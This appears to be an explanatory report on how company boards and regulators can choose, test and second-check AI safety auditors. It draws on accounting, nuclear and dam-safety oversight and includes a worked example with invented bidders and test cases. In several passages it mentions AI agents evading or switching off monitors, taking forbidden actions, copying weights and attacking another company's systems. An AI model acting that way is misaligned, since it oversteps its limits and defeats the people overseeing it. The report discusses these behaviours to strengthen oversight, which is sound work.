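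The rules are changing too. In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is still a large body, with a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In November it created five enforcement units, one of them for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

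Boards can find out more than the public can. The PCAOB lets audit firms show their clients' audit committees the findings it does not publish. Kramer suggests asking a firm what changed between the draft report and the final one, who asked for the change and why. An AI developer's board can ask the same questions of an accounting firm that bids for its safety audit. The answers will be about financial audits, but they should show how the firm responds to criticism of its work.

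### What gave nuclear peer review its force

Peer review has a better reputation in nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It reviews power plants rather than auditors, but it faces the same problem of getting colleagues to criticise one another. Its teams combine permanent staff with engineers and operators borrowed from other companies. They visit each plant about every two years, watch people work for roughly two weeks and grade the plant from 1 to 5.

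In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why companies took these grades seriously. INPO announced them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face all the others. The companies' shared insurer considered the grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's inspector, could shut a plant down. Every company also knew that another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them.

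INPO had complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but criticism alone had not been enough. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left within months.

American plants became much more reliable during INPO's first two decades, but the government tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO teams and government inspectors had both visited while the hole was growing.

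### Should AI companies review one another?

In September 2026, Elon Musk called on AI companies to test each other's models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".

One advantage of this idea is that AI companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and those people would need little training. The accounting evidence also suggests that competitors are tougher reviewers than friends.

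But a rival could use what it learns to copy a model, or exaggerate a fault to delay the model's release. Most American power companies of the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a visitor from another utility had little to steal. AI developers guard their methods closely. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment because the evidence might have helped competitors, and the company would presumably show those competitors even less.

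The companies might also go easy on each other. The accountants' professional body banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other. Four companies could follow that rule by reviewing one another in a circle, but they would still know that a harsh review might lead to one in return.

Musk's proposal, as reported, lacks the features that made INPO effective, such as permanent staff, a common grading scale, an insurer that reacts to the grades and a regulator that can close a plant. Companies could copy more of INPO by lending engineers to an independent team for a few months at a time. The team's own staff would lead each review and write the verdict, and nobody would examine a direct competitor's most valuable secrets alone. Even then, these reviews would supplement an outside audit rather than replace it, because the whole industry may prefer not to report a danger that all its models share.

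### Many reviews of the same dam

On 7 February 2017, part of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke up while it was releasing water. Operators reduced the flow, the lake rose, and water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The ground below it eroded so fast that officials feared the emergency spillway would collapse, and on 12 February they ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate.

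Experts had examined the dam many times. State inspectors visited every year, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required an independent consultant to inspect it every five years. Specialists had also held workshops to list the ways the dam could fail.

An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that the weakness dated from the 1960s. The builders had laid parts of the concrete chute on poor, weathered rock, and the slab was thin above its drains. The slab cracked soon after construction, and engineers repaired the cracks repeatedly and came to see them as normal. Old geological records described the poor rock, but the reviewers had not properly compared those records with the design. The forensic team concluded that inspecting a dam by eye is necessary but not enough.

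Ten reviews offer little more protection than one if every reviewer starts from the last reviewer's conclusions. For example, an early auditor might decide that a company's monitoring system catches nearly all dangerous actions by its AI agents. Later auditors might check each year that the system is switched on, without examining the first auditor's evidence. Every few years, a board should have a new team examine that evidence before reading the earlier reports.

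FERC changed its rules in December 2021. Owners of covered dams must now have a comprehensive assessment every ten years, including a review of the original design and construction, with a lighter inspection halfway between assessments. The old rules focused on the qualifications of an individual consultant. Under the new rules, the owner must propose a team and show that its members have the expertise that the particular dam requires, and FERC must approve the team before it starts work.

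A regulator could quite easily use this arrangement for AI auditors. The developer would submit its list of possible faults with the name of the person who would look for each one, and officials could reject a team with nobody qualified to examine, say, the company's internal agents. The officials would need advice on whether some of the people named were qualified, but they could see without help if a fault had no name beside it.

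### Plans for a body to oversee AI auditors

No AI body yet does what the PCAOB does for accountants. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would come closest. They want it to be a non-profit so that it can change its methods as fast as the industry does. As a first step that needs no new law, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and to publish the results.

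The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to design such a body carefully. If one official can replace its board and cut its budget, auditors may expect leniency after an election. Fixed terms for board members and a levy that nobody can quickly cut would help. Publishing the draft findings that the board drops, along with its reasons for dropping them, would also help.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in July 2026, which would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht. An industry body could pay for scarce experts and start quickly. But it would examine models, so somebody else would still have to examine the auditors.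 Its members would also have a strong interest in standards they already meet. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty to fix the problems the testers find.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft law by two members of the House of Representatives (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would go further than Illinois has. It would allow only licensed "independent verification organizations" to carry out the audits it requires. These auditors would check whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse their reports.

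Officials who read every report could notice an auditor that never finds anything, but judging an individual audit would be harder. Under the draft, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Two competent auditors could weigh the benefits and risks differently from the same evidence, and an inspector would struggle to prove either wrong. The inspector could much more easily show that an auditor had failed to check the release records.

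### What a board can arrange now

A board can hire a second evaluator to read the first one's file without waiting for any of these bodies. The first evaluator should not review the second's work for any client, and the second should report to the independent directors. The median PCAOB inspection of a smaller audit firm took four days of fieldwork, so a review of one AI audit might take a week or two.

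The developer has to agree before the audit starts to let the reviewer read the audit file, because the file will contain the developer's secrets. The board should ask the reviewer for one of three verdicts on each main conclusion: the evidence supports it, the evidence doesn't support it, or the file contains too little evidence to tell. The board should also ask for a list of every unresolved disagreement between the reviewer and the auditor.

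### Who checks the checker?

The reviewer may be careless or too friendly with the auditor, so the board could hire somebody to check the reviewer, and then somebody to check that person, but each new check catches fewer faults. Suppose 100 auditors have each missed or hidden a fault. An inspector reads 20 of their files and catches the fault in 10. Another checker rereads four of those 20 files. About two of the four contain a fault that the inspector missed. The checker catches one, and a further check would find almost nothing.

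A higher level of review helps mainly because people work more carefully when somebody may check them. But it can also make the level below it worse. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, and Kramer worries that its pressure made the PCAOB's inspections softer.

Checkers who want different things therefore help more than a long chain of command. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to complain if a public inspector becomes lenient. The inspector can object if the insurer ignores disasters larger than its policy covers. Each needs enough access to see what the other has missed, and permission to say so publicly.

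The chain of checks can reasonably stop at one whose result a non-expert can see. Lennox and Pittman cite a study of 316 early PCAOB reports on small audit firms. In 22 of them, the PCAOB disclosed that its inspection had led a company to correct its published accounts. Anyone could see from those corrections that the inspectors had found something real. If an AI developer repaired a fault that a reviewer found and the auditor had missed, that would be similar evidence in the reviewer's favour.

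A board can also give the reviewer a known-answer test. A specialist takes an old audit file, removes the evidence for three of its ten conclusions and seals a list of the three. If the reviewer identifies those three and accepts the other seven, the board has good reason to trust the reviewer's reading of the real file. It can then stop checking the reviewer and spend the rest of its money on the audit.

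## A selection worked through with numbers

The selection below is invented, and so are the bidders and their scores. An AI developer's board has given three independent directors five weeks to hire a safety auditor, one week more than the companies in the White House accord gave themselves. None of the directors has technical training. They have three bids:

- A large accounting firm, which audits information controls and has its own penetration testers, asks for $1.4 million.
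- A non-profit evaluator with 35 staff, which has published four reports on AI models, asks for $1.2 million.
- A security testing company, which has worked for the developer for three years, asks for $900,000.

| Week | What the directors do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | List the faults the auditor must be able to find, write the rules that disqualify a bidder, and order test cases |
| 2 | Check the bidders' ties, then their credentials |
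| 3 | Give the remaining bidders a known-answer test |
| 4 | Score past claims and question an outside adviser |
| 5 | Choose an auditor and sign the contract |

### Rules before rankings

The directors use the developer's published claims to list four possible faults. Staff might release a model without the required sign-off. The company's tests might miss a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A thief might be able to copy the weights. The directors most fear the fourth fault, that the company's own AI agents might take forbidden actions without setting off an alarm.

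Before opening the bids, they also agree to reject any bidder that:

- would be checking work it designed, sold or ran;
- would get more than 20% of its income from the developer;
- has a lead auditor who owns shares in the developer or a competitor and won't sell them;
- refuses to take a known-answer test;
- refuses to meet the directors without management in the room.

Two of the bidders have problems they can fix. One of the non-profit's testers is discussing a job with the developer, so the non-profit takes that person off the team. The accounting firm installed the developer's payroll software, which the audit won't cover. The firm agrees not to sell the developer anything else during the contract.

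The directors reject the security company because it can't fix its problems by the deadline. It gets 45% of its income from the developer, and it runs the system that watches the developer's servers for intruders.

Management objects, because the security company came first on its own scorecard. Each score is out of 10.

| | Weight | Accounting firm | Non-profit | Security company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
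| Skill | 40% | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Experience | 20% | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Price and speed | 20% | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Independence | 20% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.0** | **6.8** | **7.4** |

The security company wins even though management gave it 1 out of 10 for independence. If it found 90% of faults and reported only 10% of those, the directors would hear about 9 of every 100 faults.

Raising the weight of independence to 30%, and reducing the others in proportion, would put the non-profit first. That fixes only this case, because another bidder's high scores could still outweigh a fatal weakness. Anyone who can change the weights after reading the bids can also choose the winner.

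Checking for conflicts of interest early also saves the cost of testing a bidder that the directors can't hire. It helps the directors judge those conflicts fairly too, since they may look for reasons to excuse them after watching a bidder do brilliantly on a test.

A strict rule might exclude the best tester available because it gets 21% of its income from the developer, even though 21% is hardly worse than 19%. The directors should therefore keep the list of strict rules short and use it only for weaknesses that no other strength could offset.

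### Credentials, test and past claims

The accounting firm's licence and its work on SOC 2 reports are relevant to the fault about missing sign-offs. Its accreditation to certify AI management systems belongs to a sister company that has nobody on the proposed team. The non-profit has no certificates, but one of its testers developed a widely used test of models' hacking ability. Neither bidder has a credential that covers AI agents.

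The directors' specialist has prepared 20 cases. Ten are sets of release records, six of which are missing approvals. The other ten are logs of AI agents at work, six of which show an agent getting round a control. The remaining four cases in each group are clean.

| | Accounting firm | Non-profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty release records found | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms on clean release records | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
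| Faulty agent logs found | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| False alarms on clean agent logs | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **All cases judged correctly** | **15 of 20** | **14 of 20** |

The accounting firm has the higher total, but it missed five of the six faults of the type the directors fear most. Six cases are too few to measure its skill precisely, but an auditor that normally finds 60% of such faults would find one or none of six only about 4% of the time. The directors have no time to test for hacking ability or theft, so they will make those tests a condition of the contract.

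In week 4, a director goes through the non-profit's four reports and finds nine claims that events could have proved wrong. Seven held up. One of the other two was that a safeguard would resist attack, but outside researchers broke it within a month. The non-profit published a correction the same week. The accounting firm has never reported on an AI model, so the directors treat its record there as unknown. They call two of its penetration-testing clients, whose engineers each describe a serious hole the firm found.

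The outside adviser used to test models for a government and has no ties to either bidder. When the directors ask what each plan would miss, the adviser points out that both plans cover only the released model and neither would check whether the company's agents could copy the weights. The directors expand the audit's scope to include the company's internal models and the agents' access to the weights.

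### A joint bid with one lead

Neither remaining bidder can cover the whole list, and Latham & Watkins expects Illinois developers to find few qualified candidates too. Brundage and colleagues suggest large professional firms could hire AI specialists as subcontractors or form a consortium with them.

The directors ask the two bidders to work together. If the accounting firm had judged the release records and the non-profit had judged the agent logs, they would have got 18 of the 20 test cases right. The directors know this only because they tested the bidders separately. In a joint test, one bidder's skill could have hidden the other's weakness.

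They make the accounting firm the lead, because it has the staff to run a large audit and keep the evidence in order. But the firm can't tell whether the non-profit's findings about agents are right, and it might soften them to please the client. Suppose the non-profit finds 80% of the faults in its area and reports 90% of those to the lead, which passes on 75% of what it receives. The directors would hear about 54% of the faults instead of the 72% the non-profit reported.

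The contract therefore lets the non-profit write and sign its own chapter and speak directly to the directors. The accounting firm remains responsible for the whole audit, including any work not assigned to either team. The joint price is $1.5 million. The non-profit gets $600,000, which is about 8% of its income, compared with 15% if it had won the whole contract.

### What a clean report is worth

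Suppose the auditors later deliver a clean report. How much it should reassure the directors depends on how likely a material fault was beforehand and how good the auditors are.

If 300 of 1,000 developers have a material fault, an auditor that finds 80% of these faults and reports 90% of those it finds will report 216 and give the other 84 developers a clean report. If it also wrongly reports a fault at 5% of the 700 developers without one, the remaining 665 will get a clean report. So 84 of its 749 clean reports, about 11%, will go to developers with a material fault.

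The general formula is

*chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − ci) / [p(1 − ci) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

where *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit, *c* is competence, *i* is independence and *f* is the false alarm rate. The top line is the chance that there is a fault and the reader never hears of it. The bottom line adds the chance that there is no fault and no false alarm. The formula leaves out the unusual case in which an auditor misses the real fault and reports an imaginary one.

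If the auditor still finds 80% of faults but reports only a quarter of those, a clean report leaves about a 27% chance of a fault. The directors' estimate before the audit was 30%, so they have paid for almost no information. An honest auditor that finds only 20% of faults and reports them all leaves the same 27% chance.

The starting figure is a guess, so the directors should try several.

| Chance of a fault before the audit | After a clean report, if the auditor finds 80% and reports 90% of those | After a clean report, if it finds 80% and reports 25% of those, or finds 20% and reports all |
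| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 11% | 27% |
| 50% | 23% | 46% |
| 70% | 41% | 66% |

A clean report from a good auditor is reassuring when the company was probably sound already. If the directors thought before the audit that a fault was as likely as not, there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance of a fault after a clean report.

A clean report is weaker evidence when the auditor's access is restricted. If the better auditor can look in only half the places where a fault might be, its competence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A 30% chance of a fault before the audit then falls only to 22% after a clean report.

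If a second, equally good auditor also gives a clean report, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, the chance of a fault falls from 11% to about 4%. A single auditor would have to find and report about 92% of faults to do as well. But if the two auditors use the same tests and miss the same things, the chance stays close to 11%.

The false alarm rate matters more when an auditor reports a fault than when it gives a clean report. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a fault reported by the better auditor has an 86% chance of being real. Raising the rate to 20% lowers that chance to 61%, but raises the chance of a fault after a clean report only from 11% to 13%.

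### Reading the first report

The auditors deliver a clean report in May. The directors can't judge the tests, but they can ask five questions about them.

**What did the auditors examine?** *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, says that reports should name who built and ran each one and state any limits on access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, adds the risks that a test is meant to detect and the contexts to which its results apply. The directors compare the versions in the report with a list of everything the company runs. They find that customers have been using a newer version since April, and that staff use an internal model with wider permissions. The auditors never saw the internal model, although it was in scope. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness", and it can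 make an audit misleading about the company even when its findings on the best-behaved model are correct.

**What did the company refuse?** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the outside investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI did agree to extra visits when they needed six days on site instead of the planned two. In the invented audit, the company withheld some of the agents' logs, so the directors ask the non-profit which conclusions might change if it saw them. If the report had listed no refusals, the directors should have asked whether the auditors had requested anything that the company didn't offer.

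**What would have counted as a failure?** Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. The directors can ask for that plan and check its date. They should also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires at least a list of the methods used to do this. Testers may leave out details that would help an attacker if they have shared those details with at least one third party, such as a government institute. The directors can ask who received them.

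A director can compare the draft the company saw with the final report, and needs no technical knowledge to notice that "an agent switched off its monitor" has become "monitoring could be more robust". Some changes will be honest corrections, and the auditor's record of the company's requests should help to show which. Cuts can be harder to see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission, and recommends that evaluators say whether any cuts affect their conclusions.

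**When do the findings expire?** According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. The directors ask the auditors for a short list of these conditions, such as "until the agents get new tools or until 31 October, whichever comes first". The directors also name an employee who must tell them when a condition fails.

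Some signs of a poor audit are visible to any careful reader:

- The conclusion is about the whole company, but the auditor spent three weeks with one model.
- The report names a model without giving its version.
- The auditor "found no evidence" of a danger and doesn't say how many times it looked.
- Most of the evidence is what managers told the auditor.
- Every finding is about paperwork, and fixing all of them would cost the company almost nothing.
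- The limits on the work appear only in an appendix.
- The auditor can't name anything it would have done with another month.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so the directors should ask for one. If they see several of these, they should pay another evaluator to read the audit file before relying on the report.

### A regulator with a redacted report

Suppose an official at the Illinois emergency management agency receives a redacted clean report in 2028. The developer chose the auditor, and the official knows nothing about it. The auditor might report 72% of faults, like the better auditor above, or only 20%, like the worse ones. If the official considers these equally likely and starts from a 30% chance of a fault, the clean report lowers that chance to about 20%.

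The official can narrow this down by following the directors' steps, though most of them only in part.

| Step | What the official can do | What Section 10 of the Act doesn't let the official do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required findings | Write a list of faults and compare it with the method in the report | Order the auditor to look for a fault it left out |
| Conflicts | Investigate the people and conflicts named in the report | Reject the auditor before it starts |
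| Credentials | Check registers and ask the bodies that issued the certificates | Require a particular credential |
| Known-answer test | Invite the auditor to take one | Make it take one |
| Past claims | Compare its reports with later incidents | See the claims that the developer redacted |
| Outside advice | Show experts the published version | Show them the full report or the audit file |

An auditor's past claims may be the official's best source of evidence, because the agency can check them against information about other companies that most boards never see. According to Latham & Watkins, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and normally send the agency a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The Act also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the agency. If an auditor praises a company's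 monitoring of its AI agents and an incident report from the same month describes agents evading it, the official can ask about the discrepancy.

The official can also learn from the redactions and the developer's reasons for them, and can mark which conclusions have lost their evidence. If most of the cuts are in the chapter on agents, the official should treat that chapter as unverified and ask the auditor whether its conclusion depends on the missing material. Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to answer.

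Asking the developer for the report again won't help, because the Illinois General Assembly gave officials access on request only "with redactions". But the developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards. If the attorney general sued over a false safety statement, or argued that the auditor lacked the competence the Act requires, a court could probably order the developer to produce it. The threat of a fine is weak, however. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

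The most useful new power would be access to the full report and the audit file, since officials could then hire an expert to check the auditor's reasoning. A power to approve the team in advance would prevent some bad audits, and a power to order back-checks would let officials find out whether the auditor's account was true.

A developer could give officials some of this access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that the contract could let evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report about especially serious or unresolved dangers. Companies may resist because such a report could lead to legal trouble. The agency can also formally ask for more power. By January 2029, and every year after, it must send the General Assembly and the governor a report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act.
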